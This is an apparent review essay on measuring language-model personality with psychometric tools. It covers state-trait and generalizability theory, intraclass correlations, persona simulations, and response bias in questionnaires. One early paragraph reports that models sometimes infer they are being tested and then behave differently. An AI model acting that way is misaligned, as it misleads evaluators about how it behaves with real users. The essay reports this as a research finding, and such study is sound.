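The formula also describes human behaviour, since a week of someone's behaviour is a weighted sum over situations. Han and colleagues draw on Whole Trait Theory to suggest that a model's variation between settings may be adaptation rather than inconsistency. This reading is reasonable, but people and models could show similar patterns for quite different reasons.

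People partly choose their situations, so the weights w partly reflect the person. For example, an extravert who goes to more parties will have more extraverted states as a result. By contrast, users and developers decide which contexts an assistant meets in use, and an evaluator decides which it meets in a test.

Testers can also repeat an occasion exactly. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) labels human behaviour by both context and time, since a person can return to the same online forum a week later. By then the person remembers the first visit. A tester can return a model to the same point in a conversation and ask the same question a thousand times without any attempt affecting the next. Testers can therefore measure sampling noise directly, which researchers can't do with people. The restart is exact only if the weights, settings and tools are unchanged and no memory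 feature carries anything over.

Copying a model makes large samples easy to collect, but a thousand copies still count as one participant. They give a precise estimate for one unit and no information about how units differ. Without a memory feature, the model also doesn't reflect or get tired between conversations, as a person might, so a difference between Monday's replies and Friday's has to come from the context, chance or a change to the unit.

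Controlling the situations also has a drawback. Williams and colleagues note that models sometimes infer that they are being tested and then behave differently. People do this too, but an artificial test of a model may contain clues that never appear in ordinary use. Replies collected in such tests show how the model behaves in contexts that look like tests, and those contexts may make up almost none of the distribution that matters to users.

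### Whether to call the result a trait

*A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explicitly proposes defining the personality of language models as a distribution. Four models each completed a Big Five questionnaire 100 times, along with reworded versions and a Myers-Briggs type test. Their answers varied but clustered around one or two neighbouring options. On the standard Big Five version, the variance of the trait scores ranged from 1.4 for conscientiousness in GPT-4o to 11.9 for neuroticism in Llama3.1-8B, a much smaller model.

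They therefore proposed an "Ecological Distribution-based Personality Definition", which defines a model's personality as the mean and variance of its scores over many runs. Personality in this sense depends on the context and differs between models. The case for this definition is strong, though limited. The Llama model's neuroticism score averaged 34.5 with a standard deviation of 3.4, so one run could easily give 31 and the next 38, and neither would be its real score.

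The evidence for the details is weaker. Wang and colleagues concluded that the scores follow a normal distribution, but they illustrated this with a curve that a spreadsheet function calculated from a mean and standard deviation, which gives a bell shape for any data. They also repeated one questionnaire 100 times, which estimates p(s | M, c) for only one context, so the variance is mostly sampling noise. Estimating an "ecological" distribution would require a range of contexts from real use.

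Their finding that models are much less stable than people rests on two different measures. For people, they correlated the scores from two sittings and found correlations of .76 to .90 on the standard Big Five version. For each model, they calculated the variance of its scores over 100 runs. A correlation of r implies a within-person variance of roughly (1 − r) times the total variance. If people's neuroticism scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, a correlation of .90 would imply a within-person variance of about 10. That is close to the Llama model's 11.9 and well above GPT-4o's 2.3, so the comparison doesn't show that people are more stable than models.

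Harry and Feng found the reverse when they had language models act out fixed written profiles of people in different situations. Each simulated person behaved almost identically across situations, while real people vary much more. The two findings can both be true, because a model could give noisy answers to one repeated question and still adapt too little when the situation changes.

Some objections concern the word "trait" itself rather than the quality of this evidence. A human trait belongs to someone who persists from one occasion to the next. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that the lasting conversation partner is an illusion, because only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also carries forward a great deal of internal information about earlier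 tokens. Even if they are right, that information connects only the steps within a conversation, not separate conversations.

The word also encourages people to treat a description as a cause. If agreeableness is only the name of a distribution, "It flattered him because it is agreeable" adds nothing to the record of flattering replies. We can call a friend sociable without naming a range of situations, because the friend's life provides one. Calling an assistant sociable without naming a range hides the choice of how much weight to give each situation.

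Loi proposes a way to talk about an assistant's character without settling who or what has it. Experienced listeners can recognise David Gilmour's style in an unfamiliar guitar solo, even when somebody else is playing. The style is a real pattern that supports expectations about new solos, but it is not an additional individual. Loi argues that an assistant's manner could be real in the same sense, provided that people can recognise it in new tasks with the brand name and stock phrases removed. Nobody has yet shown that people can do this for Claude.

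On this view, "trait" can name stable properties of a distribution, as long as the unit and range of use are stated. Stability can then be tested by checking whether a distribution estimated from a random half of the contexts matches the other half. The WildChat results suggest that predicting behaviour in a kind of context missing from the sample is much harder, and an assistant whose distribution passes the first test may well fail this one.

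## Separating stable character, situation and noise

Suppose a tester rates one reply from each of two assistants for warmth, and the first scores 4 while the second scores 3. The first assistant may be warmer in general, it may be warmer only in the kind of conversation the tester chose, or its reply may have been warm by chance. More scores help only if the tester collects them in a way that distinguishes these explanations. Psychologists have two closely related methods for this. Latent state-trait theory splits a score into trait, situation and error, and generalizability theory estimates how much error each feature of a test adds.

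### From a score to a trait

Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus error. Latent state-trait theory adds that every measurement takes place in some situation, so the true score at a given moment belongs to a person in that situation. In the notation of Nacke and Mayer (2025), in *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory*, the first step is

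score = latent state + error, or Y = τ + ε

Heo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models*, define the latent state τ as the expected score for this person in this situation. It is the average they would get if they could go through exactly the same moment many times. The error ε is the gap between that average and the actual score. The second step divides the latent state itself:

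latent state = trait + state residual, or τ = ξ + ζ

The trait ξ is the person's expected score across situations, and the state residual ζ is how far the present situation moves them from that score.

A person's latent state is hypothetical, but a tester can estimate a chat model's latent state by drawing many replies from one context. Suppose an assistant's warmth averages 3.5 across all contexts of interest and 2.9 across many replies to one refund dispute. Its trait is 3.5, its latent state in the dispute is 2.9, and its state residual there is −0.6. If a single reply to the dispute scores 3.2, the error is +0.3.

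The definitions make the three parts uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the scores. Three ratios follow:

consistency = Var(ξ) / Var(Y)

occasion specificity = Var(ζ) / Var(Y)

reliability = consistency + occasion specificity

Reliability in this sense means freedom from error, so a reliable score need not be stable. Nacke and Mayer use anxiety as an example. A questionnaire about how anxious people generally are should have high consistency, and one about how anxious they feel right now should have high occasion specificity, but both could have a reliability of .9.

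They also define a within-person reliability, Var(ζ) / (Var(ζ) + Var(ε)), which is the share of a person's variation between occasions that isn't error. It can be high even when people hardly vary. If the trait accounts for 90 per cent of the variance, the situation for 8 and error for 2, occasion specificity is only .08 but within-person reliability is .80. This is the ratio to use for judging whether an assistant's changes between contexts are more than noise.

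An ICC calculated from repeated scores estimates consistency. *Analyzing latent state-trait and multiple-indicator latent growth curve models*, for example, interprets ICCs of .32 to .36 for three questions about mood as trait effects. The remaining .64 to .68 of the variance includes error as well as occasion specificity.

One score per occasion can't separate that remainder into situation and noise. Heo and colleagues simulated data with a known reliability and then tried to recover it. When situations strongly influenced scores, analysing one score per occasion underestimated reliability by about half, because it counted the effect of the situation as error. Analysing two scores per occasion was off by less than 1 per cent. Psychologists therefore ask several questions each time, and a tester can draw several replies from each context. Having two raters score the same reply would measure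 their disagreement but not sampling noise, because both would read the same tokens.

### Random and fixed situations

In the simplest version of the theory, researchers neither choose nor record the situations. *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible* (Tinhof and Mayer, 2025) calls these random situations. The state residual then combines a situation's effect on all assistants with its additional effect on a particular assistant. For example, a refund dispute may lower every assistant's warmth by 0.5 points and one assistant's by a further 0.3. If each assistant faces different situations, the tester sees a drop of 0.8 and cannot separate the two effects.

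Researchers can separate stable character, situation and noise by choosing the situations in advance and putting everyone through the same ones, preferably more than once. In Tinhof and Mayer's example, 425 people filled in a Big Five questionnaire on two occasions about 11 days apart, each time answering once for their everyday life and once for how they are on the internet. The analysis gives each person a separate trait level for each setting. It can then estimate the average difference between the two settings, and whether people who are more anxious offline also tend to be more anxious online.

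Test prompts can be random or fixed situations. Prompts drawn at random from ordinary use are random situations and support a claim about ordinary use. A hand-picked set with a refund dispute and a conversation about bereavement consists of fixed situations, and supports separate claims about warmth in disputes and warmth towards the bereaved. The data don't justify treating the hand-picked set as a random sample and combining these two narrow claims into a broad one.

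If a model has no memory feature, running the same dispute twice shows only sampling noise, so a tester has to write several disputes to measure how the model's warmth varies among them.

Even situations that researchers treat as random may differ in kind. *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models* gives the example of a study's first session, when participants are often still getting used to the procedure. Separate conversations with a chat model avoid this problem, but it could return if a tester asks all the questions in one long conversation, where the first answer becomes part of the context for the second.

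### Generalizability theory

Latent state-trait theory has one term for the situation and one for error. A test of an assistant can vary in more ways, since the tester chooses the contexts, the wording of the instructions or questions, and the number of replies to draw. Generalizability theory gives each of these its own variance. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains the theory for researchers who use language models to grade texts.

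The researcher first decides what the scores should distinguish, which the theory calls the object of measurement. For Kishore it is the texts, and for a persona study it is the models, or more exactly the units. The researcher then decides which conditions would have been equally acceptable. For instance, any polite paraphrase of a question might do, but one that changes the question's meaning creates a different test. Contexts, wordings and repeated samples are facets, conditions the researcher could have chosen differently without changing the aim of the test.

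*Interrelationships Between Latent State-Trait Theory and Generalizability Theory* (Vispoel, Xu and Schneider, 2022) shows that common generalizability designs are special cases of latent state-trait models. For a test in which every model receives every context in every wording, the two frameworks' terms correspond as follows.

| Source of variance | What it means | State-trait term |
|---|---|---|
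| Model | Some models are warmer on average | Trait |
| Model by context | A context changes some models more than others | State residual, the part specific to the unit |
| Model by wording | A wording changes some models more than others | Method effect |
| Residual | Replies differ under identical conditions | Error |

The wording row shows why the extra detail matters. If a model seems warmer whenever questions are informal, and the tester uses only informal questions, the added warmth will appear on every occasion. A state-trait analysis would then count it as part of the trait.

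Contexts and wordings can also raise or lower all the models' scores together. These shifts don't change the ranking, so a tester who only wants to know which model is warmest can ignore them. But they matter when a tester checks a model against a fixed threshold or compares it with results from a laboratory that used other prompts. Kishore gives one coefficient for rankings and one for absolute levels, and the one for absolute levels is never higher than the one for rankings.

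With only one reply per combination of model, context and wording, the residual mixes chance variation with any three-way interaction, such as a particular model responding oddly to a particular wording in a particular context. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) has this limitation, since its design crosses writers, tasks and raters and leaves the three-way interaction in the residual. A second reply to each combination is enough to separate the interaction from chance.

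### How many contexts, wordings and samples

Suppose that a pilot study of several models' warmth gives these variances: 0.10 between models, 0.20 for model by context, 0.08 for model by wording and 0.12 for the residual, with no three-way interaction. If the tester averages each model's scores over n_c contexts, n_w wordings and n_r samples of each combination, the generalizability coefficient is

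G = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.20/n_c + 0.08/n_w + 0.12/(n_c × n_w × n_r))

It runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the correlation we should expect between the models' scores in this study and their scores in a second study of the same size with newly chosen contexts and wordings.

With one context, one wording and one sample, the coefficient is 0.10/0.50, or 0.20. Running the same prompt a thousand times reduces the residual to almost nothing but raises the coefficient only to 0.26, because the other two error terms are unchanged. More samples cannot raise it above 0.10/0.38.

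This tester would probably be very confident in the result, since the models' scores from two batches of a thousand samples would correlate above .999. But if another laboratory did the same with a different prompt, its scores would correlate with the first tester's at only about .26, because each would have precisely measured how the models respond to a single prompt.

| Contexts | Wordings | Samples | Replies per model | Coefficient |
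|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.26 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 5 | 2 | 200 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 200 | 0.84 |

Twenty contexts, five wordings and two samples of each combination give a coefficient of 0.79 with a fifth of the replies. Using a different context for each of the 200 replies is worse, because the single wording then becomes the main source of error. Once the pilot has ruled out a three-way interaction, it is also better to replace the second sample with five more wordings, which raises the coefficient to 0.84.

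All these figures depend on treating the contexts as a random sample. If the tester cares about only one context, the model-by-context variance is part of what they want to measure, not error. The thousand samples of one prompt then give (0.10 + 0.20)/0.38, which is again 0.79. They are therefore a reasonable basis for a claim about the model's warmth in refund disputes, but a very poor one for a claim about its warmth in general.

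Kishore's worked example has the same pattern. It uses artificial data in which three language models grade 120 short texts with four versions of the instructions, five times each. For a single model and prompt, agreement between the repeated runs was between .91 and .94, which most researchers would consider excellent. The coefficient for generalizing to other models and prompts was .74. Five runs raised it to .78, while four calls spread over two models and two prompts raised it to .88. Kishore chose the variances, so the example shows how the method works but gives little evidence of how large these effects are in practice.

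A good coefficient can also reflect a shared bias. Kishore built in a tendency for all the models to reward longer texts, and the analysis counted this as signal because every model and prompt shared it. Similarly, if raters mistake long replies for warm ones, models that write long replies will consistently get high warmth scores.

### Two ways to misread an intraclass correlation

Many persona studies test a single model, so they have no variance between units to measure, and an ICC for units is undefined rather than zero. An ICC of zero would mean that the tester had compared several models and found no difference between them. With one model, the tester can still estimate how much scores vary between contexts and within a context, and those may be the figures that matter to a developer with a single product.

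Software will often still produce an ICC for a single model by treating something other than models as the targets to be distinguished. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for checking which brands language models recommend, uses the variance between prompts as the numerator, which makes sense for an audit of prompts. A persona study that used the same formula would get a high ICC when different contexts reliably bring out different behaviour, and a reader could mistake that for evidence of stability. *PTCBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of how personality scores change with context, describes the between-target variance in its ICC as variance between "subjects (or measurement targets)". It helps to check what the targets are before interpreting any ICC of this kind.

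When many models are compared, a low ICC may mean only that they are alike, as it may with people. If the variance between models in the same pilot study were 0.01 instead of 0.10, the coefficient would drop from 0.20 to 0.02 for one reply and from 0.79 to 0.27 for the design with 200 replies, although each model would vary exactly as much as before.

Such similarity is a realistic possibility, because developers train their models on similar text and want similar things from them. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons, and the models' ratings agreed more closely with one another than with those of trained human observers. Rating lessons differs from having a persona, and models can agree on which lesson is best but differ in how generously they rate overall. Still, I would not be surprised if default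 assistant personas were similar enough to produce low ICCs on many characteristics.

The ICC can also overstate stability. Adding a unit with a system prompt for a surly pirate persona raises the variance between units, and therefore the ICC, without making any unit steadier. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that the written persona largely predicted GPT-5-mini's answers when it played survey respondents. A high ICC across such personas mostly reflects how different the researchers made the descriptions.

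It therefore seems sensible to publish the variances, in squared scale points, alongside any ratio. The variances also need intervals. In Kishore's example, the estimated variance between the three models was 0.077, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Kishore treated that variance as one of several sources of error, but in a persona study it would be the numerator of the ICC.

### The Chameleon study

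*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) applied state-trait theory to the online writing of human Reddit users and reported that 72 to 74 per cent of the variance lies within persons. The figure is easy to misquote because the paper is about language models, but it does not estimate how much they vary.

The Chameleon dataset contains 5,001 posts by 1,667 people, three per person, each from a different forum. One method extracted features from each post by looking up words in dictionaries, and another used a language model. GPT-4o then used the features to fill in questionnaires as if it were the post's author, which gave scores on 26 characteristics, including the Big Five. The average ICC was .26 with the dictionary method and .28 with the language model method.

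Harry and colleagues call everything else occasion specificity, but their formula combines the state with the error, and there are signs that the error is large. If both methods measured neuroticism well, a post that scored high with one should score high with the other. For the same characteristic, the two sets of scores correlated at only .06 on average. Whole profiles of 26 scores agreed much better, at .71, but the published formula appears to use raw scores. Most people's raw scores are higher for kindness than for fondness for gambling, so even the profiles of two unrelated posts would probably look similar.

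Not all of the within-person variance can be noise, because posts in a personal finance forum scored higher on concern for security and achievement than posts in a general forum with both methods. Harry and colleagues also argue that noise would have made the ICCs differ more among the 26 characteristics. I find this unconvincing because the way they seem to have calculated the ICC would give similar values for pure noise.

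Imagine that the users do not differ at all and that every score is noise with a variance of 1. The average of three posts then has a variance of 1/3. Dividing this by itself plus the within-person variance gives

(1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.25

Nearly all the reported ICCs lie between .25 and .30, very close to this figure. Harry and colleagues say that having only three posts per person inflates their estimate of the differences between people. When Harry and Feng corrected for this, the between-person share of variance for the Big Five fell to about 1.3 per cent. Without the correction, a true share of 1.3 per cent would appear as about 26 per cent, which is what the first paper found.

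The corrected figure is far below the 18 to 33 per cent found by experience sampling in daily life. Three posts scored in this way are probably a very weak measure of stable character, since it would be odd if people on Reddit had almost none.

Harry and colleagues also tested language models and concluded that they are "state-blind", meaning that they barely respond to a user's psychological state. They put 127 questions to GPT-4o and two smaller models, once without a profile and once with each of six profiles, such as an anxious person who needs reassurance and an assertive high achiever. Adding any profile changed the replies, but replies under different profiles were more similar to each other than to the replies without a profile.

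The conclusion is hard to accept as it stands because the instructions in that test told the model that it *was* the person in the profile and should answer authentically. The test therefore measured how well a model plays six characters, when the question was whether it would speak differently to an anxious user and a confident one. It also collected only one reply per model, question and condition, so there is no way to tell how much two replies to the same prompt would have differed.

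### Harry and Feng on fixed personas

Harry and Feng, who also worked on Chameleon, deal with a related problem. Companies and researchers increasingly ask language models to stand in for survey respondents, and usually give the model a written profile of each person that stays the same in every situation. Harry and Feng argue that this leaves out part of how people behave. They write behaviour as

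behaviour = f(stable attributes, identity state, situation) + noise

An identity state is the role that a situation makes prominent, such as employee or parent, along with that role's norms.

The person-by-situation interaction is what remains after subtracting each person's average and each situation's average. Harry and Feng divide it into two parts. One is typical of people of the same type, as when sceptics of institutions respond coolly to an official letter. The other, which they call Δ, is specific to the individual. They claim that a simulation with fixed profiles can't reproduce Δ, however detailed the profiles or capable the model.

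Such a simulation's output depends only on the profile, the situation and sampling noise, so its interaction term can't depend on anything else. The proof requires that, once we know a person's type and demographics, neither the profile nor the situations in which we observe the person hold any further information about Δ. It also requires a technical condition that the profile and the situation are suitably independent of each other. Everything that goes into the simulation's interaction term is then unrelated to Δ, so the covariance between that term and Δ is exactly zero.

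The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends mostly on the first assumption, which fails if a written profile describes how a person's behaviour changes between situations. A fixed profile can do this, for example by mentioning that Ana is warm with customers and curt with colleagues. Harry and Feng accept that a profile built from a person's behaviour in several contexts would break the assumption, and that long interviews might.

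They offer a weaker result for such cases. If the profile and the situation leak small amounts of information ε₁ and ε₂ about Δ, and no interaction term is larger than B, the covariance is at most

4B² × √((ε₁ + ε₂)/2)

It can never exceed B², so the formula rules nothing out once the total leak reaches an eighth of a nat, or about 0.18 bits. That is less than a fifth of the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. The proof therefore meaningfully constrains thin demographic profiles but only weakly constrains rich ones.

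The theorem also allows an assistant with a fixed system prompt to behave differently across contexts. The simulation's response to a profile and a situation can be arbitrarily complex. The theorem only prevents it from matching a particular person's quirks, which an assistant doesn't have to do. The assistant's own pattern across contexts would appear as model-by-context variance, which fixed instructions don't limit.

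Harry and Feng used Claude Haiku 4.5 to simulate the Chameleon users in three ways: with a fixed profile, with the same profile plus the name of the forum, and with an identity state chosen for each forum. The between-person shares for the Big Five averaged 91, 80 and 29 per cent respectively, against 1.3 per cent in the real data. The third design came closest, but its accuracy varied widely by trait. It was nearly exact for extraversion but gave 57 per cent for agreeableness, where the real figure was 0.9 per cent. Because the real scores are so noisy, part of the gap between 91 and 1.3 per cent may come from the measurement rather than from a difference in how steadily people and simulations behave.

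None of the designs captured much of Δ. Their correlations with it averaged .026, .025 and .004, and the test could reliably detect only correlations of about .04 or more. The proof predicts low values for fixed profiles, but the design the proof was not supposed to apply to did no better.

The other experiment tried to reproduce a survey of 829 Black adults in the United States, each of whom rated one of four advertisements for a clinical trial. People who trusted the healthcare system and people who distrusted it had both responded less favourably than neutral people to an advertisement about blood pressure, relative to one about contributing to science. The survey therefore gave six negative coefficients, one for each of these two groups on each of three questions. Simulations with identity states reproduced the general effect of trust, as average appeal rose from 2.41 among the distrustful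 to 3.42 among the trusting. But they got the sign of only two of the six coefficients right, fewer than the three expected from guessing.

Fixed profiles, the design that Harry and Feng criticise, appeared to succeed by getting five right, but the number fell to zero when the researchers added one neutral sentence naming the theme of the advertisement. With 6,632 simulated respondents, random sampling is unlikely to explain this drop. Simulating more respondents with the same prompt would not remove a wording effect this large.

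## Whether personality questionnaires measure a trait in language models

A generalizability study can show that a score would stay much the same with new contexts and wordings, but not what the score measures. If models differ mainly in how they use a rating scale, a personality questionnaire could still give repeatable scores, and the scorer could mistake those differences for personality.

### The favourable case

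Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. Psychologists validate a questionnaire by looking at correlations across respondents, but a single model in its default state supplies only one score per scale. The researchers therefore created respondents by prompting each model to answer in line with short biographies, such as one about someone who works in an animal shelter and loves mushroom ravioli. Fifty biographies, five ways of introducing the items and five ways of presenting the answer options gave 1,250 combinations per model.

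For each combination, the model rated the 300 items of the IPIP-NEO, which is related to the fifty-item IPIP questionnaire, and the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory. It also took 11 tests of related characteristics, such as aggression and creativity. The researchers presented each item in a separate prompt and recorded the answer option to which the model gave the highest probability.

They first checked reliability. For a questionnaire, this usually means internal consistency, where respondents who score high on one item of a scale also score high on the others. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which applies the Spearman-Brown formula to items instead of occasions. Researchers generally accept an alpha of .7 or more. GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, Google's largest model in the study, reached .95 to .98 on all five traits.

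They then checked construct validity, the degree to which scores reflect the characteristic the scale is named after. Nobody can observe extraversion directly, so this evidence is also indirect. Scores from two extraversion questionnaires should agree (convergent validity) and should agree much less with scores for other traits (discriminant validity). Extraversion scores should also correlate with things that accompany extraversion in people, such as cheerful moods (criterion validity).

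For Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait correlated at .90 on average. This was .51 and .48 higher, respectively, than the average correlation between different traits, and the researchers required a gap of at least .40. For Llama 2-Chat 7B, a much smaller model, the same-trait correlation was .59 and the gap was .15. For base models, which have had no post-training, the two questionnaires were essentially uncorrelated, with same-trait averages between −.01 and .05.

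All these correlations are calculated across prompts given to one model. They show that a biography that makes GPT-4o look extraverted on one questionnaire also makes it look extraverted on the other. This is good evidence that the model can play a described character coherently, which matters for personas assigned by a system prompt. The correlations are not evidence that GPT-4o has a level of extraversion without a biography, or that it is more extraverted than Llama. The sample of 1,250 also contains only fifty characters, each in 25 wordings, so it is less varied than a sample of 1,250 different characters would be.

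The journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), limits its claim of reliable and valid measurement in the abstract to "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations". Citing the paper as evidence of a model's personality in its default state goes beyond what its design supports.

### Factor structures that did not match

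A questionnaire's factor structure is the pattern of which items go together. Factor analysis is used to find a few underlying dimensions, called factors, that could explain the correlations among the items. Each item has an estimated loading on each factor, which measures how strongly the two are related. A Big Five questionnaire should yield five factors. Extraversion items should load on one factor and hardly at all on the other four. Before any reverse-scoring, "Don't talk a lot" should load with the opposite sign to "Am the life of the party".

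Serapio-García and colleagues thought factor analysis was unsuitable for their data, partly because the same biographies recurred so often, but they ran an exploratory factor analysis anyway. More than 72 per cent of the items loaded on the expected factor in the two best models, compared with fewer than 45 per cent in Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, made factor structure their main test. They were concerned with measurement invariance, which a questionnaire has if respondents with the same trait level give the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to. In symbols,

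F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

where F is the distribution of the answers x, w is the trait level and v is the group. Without this property, a 4 from a person and a 4 from a model may mean different things. "I like to go to parties" separates outgoing people from reserved ones, for instance, but an assistant has no parties to go to.

The researchers gave each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a hundred biographies and had them answer the BFI-2, a newer Big Five questionnaire with 60 items. None of the models reproduced the five distinct groups of items that appear in human data. GPT-4 showed some separation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, and the other two showed very little. Yet the average alphas, which measure reliability, ran from .70 to .94, so anyone who checked only reliability would have accepted all three models' scores.

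The numerical tests of fit are less decisive than the loadings. On an index for which .95 is a common threshold for good fit, the five-factor model scored between .24 and .58 for the language models. It also fell short for people, scoring .71 on a different questionnaire, so a poor fit alone can't show that a questionnaire has a problem specific to language models.

In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) used no biographies. They gave 365 people and three GPT models the HEXACO-60, which measures six traits, and a questionnaire about darker traits such as sadistic cruelty. Each model answered about 400 times at varying temperatures. GPT-4 Turbo answered some items identically every time, which made factor analysis impossible. For the other two models, the dark-trait answers were too inconsistent with one another to analyse,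 and the first HEXACO factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items from unrelated traits.

Average scores alone would have been misleading. GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, but its dark-trait scores also correlated positively with its scores for honesty and humility, at about .4. In people, these correlations ranged from −.33 to −.57. GPT-4's correlations were also negative, and a researcher who checked nothing else might have taken them as support for the questionnaire.

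A problem with this design is that the Big Five and HEXACO factors describe how people differ from one another, whereas repeated answers from one model to one prompt differ mainly through sampling noise. There is no particular reason to expect that noise to follow the six HEXACO factors. One person who filled in the questionnaire 400 times might not reproduce the factors either. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis treats a model as a population and would not work if a model is more like an individual.

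### Separating trait from response bias

We would expect a factor made of reverse-keyed items if respondents use the scale in a fixed way regardless of an item's content. Sühr and colleagues had measured this tendency directly on the fifty-item IPIP questionnaire. After reverse-scoring, they subtracted each model's average on the reverse-keyed items from its average on the forward-keyed ones. The difference should be near zero, as it was on average in a sample of about a million people. It was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's difference was higher than that of 89 per cent of people, which is unusual but within the human range.

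In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) tested this observation more generally by treating 56 instruction-tuned models as respondents. Of these, 46 had downloadable weights and 10 were proprietary. The models answered the IPIP-NEO in their default state, with each item in a fresh chat, and the researchers compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. The models also completed 24 self-report scales and behavioural tasks about risk, which brought the total to 29 instruments, counting each Big Five scale separately.

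Their equation for respondent i's answer to item j, on a scale with midpoint m, is

x_ij = m + k_j × (θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

θ_i is the respondent's trait level, b_i is the response bias and ε_ij is noise. k_j is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The keying therefore flips the contribution of the trait but leaves the bias alone. Over many items the noise largely cancels, and the respondent's average raw answers, before any reverse-scoring, are

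forward mean: F_i = θ_i + b_i

reverse mean: R_i = 2m − θ_i + b_i

If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high forward mean will have a low reverse mean, because extraverts agree that they are the life of the party and disagree that they don't talk a lot. If respondents differ mainly in bias, those with a high forward mean will have a high reverse mean as well. The covariance across respondents makes this exact:

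Cov(F, R) = Var(b) − Var(θ)

The terms that contain both θ and b cancel, so the sign of the correlation reveals which variance is larger even if trait and bias are related. If they are unrelated, both means have the variance Var(θ) + Var(b), and the correlation ρ also gives the share of the differences that is due to bias:

Var(b) / (Var(θ) + Var(b)) = (1 + ρ) / 2

The correlation ranged from −.69 (agreeableness) to −.82 (neuroticism) in people, and from +.61 (agreeableness) to +.81 (extraversion) in the models. Bias therefore accounts for 9 to 16 per cent of the differences between people and 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between models.

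The same two means give estimates for a single respondent:

trait estimate = m + (F − R) / 2

bias estimate = (F + R) / 2 − m

A hypothetical model that averages 4 out of 5 on both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, on a scale from 1 to 5, has a trait estimate of 3 (3 + 0) and a bias estimate of +1 (4 − 3). On a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items, it would still score 4 and look fairly extraverted. The table compares it with two other hypothetical models.

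| Model | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Trait estimate | Bias estimate | Score from forward items only | Score from reverse items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |

Forward items alone can't distinguish Model 1 from Model 2, which does describe itself as extraverted. They also place Model 1 two points above Model 3, while reverse items alone place Model 1 two points below. A tester could therefore make either Model 1 or Model 3 look more extraverted by choosing which items to use. The difference Sühr and colleagues calculated is twice the bias estimate, so the models they tested had biases of about +0.3 to +0.75.

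Three other explanations do not account for the result. Five of the 56 models gave the same number to every item, but without them the correlations are still +.55 to +.74, which implies bias shares of about 78 to 87 per cent. Many reverse-keyed items contain a "not", which language models sometimes mishandle, but removing those items hardly changed the correlations. A general tendency to agree does not explain the result either, because some models gave answers towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end.

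### Why a biased score can look stable

Anything that makes a scale's items vary together raises its internal consistency. After reverse-scoring, a forward-keyed item measures θ + b and a reverse-keyed item measures θ − b, where θ is the trait and b is the response bias. The covariance between two items is therefore Var(θ) + Var(b) if they are keyed the same way and Var(θ) − Var(b) if they are keyed in opposite ways. When every item is forward-keyed, the bias raises Cronbach's alpha in the same way the trait does.

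Suppose that, across a group of models, the trait has a variance of 0.1, the bias 0.9 and the noise in each item 1.0. On a scale of ten forward-keyed items, the average correlation between items is 1.0/2.0, or .5, and alpha is .91. If five of the items are reverse-keyed instead, then after reverse-scoring, 20 of the 45 pairs of items have a covariance of 1.0 and 25 have a covariance of −0.8. The average covariance is therefore zero, and so is alpha, even though the models are the same.

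The real data follow this pattern closely. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated with the average correlation between items at −.95 for the models and −.41 for people. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alphas reached .85 to .96, which most researchers would consider good to excellent. On balanced scales, the models' answers were no longer consistent, and one task had an alpha of −.52, while people's answers stayed consistent. Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis under ten prompting conditions, which varied the order of the answer options and whether the model could see earlier items. The correlation for the models was between −.83 and −.95 in all of them.

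Retesting a model would not expose this bias, since a model that tends to choose high numbers in March will presumably do so in April if its weights are unchanged. Meyer and colleagues found that the direction and size of a model's bias stayed much the same within a questionnaire, but less so between questionnaires and behavioural tasks. In a latent state-trait analysis, such a lasting bias would add to the trait variance and so raise consistency, which readers would use as evidence of stable character.

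### What the result leaves standing

The paper's title claims more than its evidence on the most widely used assistants can support. Only ten of the models were proprietary, and their forward and reverse means were less strongly correlated than those of the open models. With ten models, a correlation of .4 would have a 95 per cent interval of about −.3 to +.8, so trait differences could still dominate. Meyer and colleagues therefore treat the results for proprietary models as descriptive.

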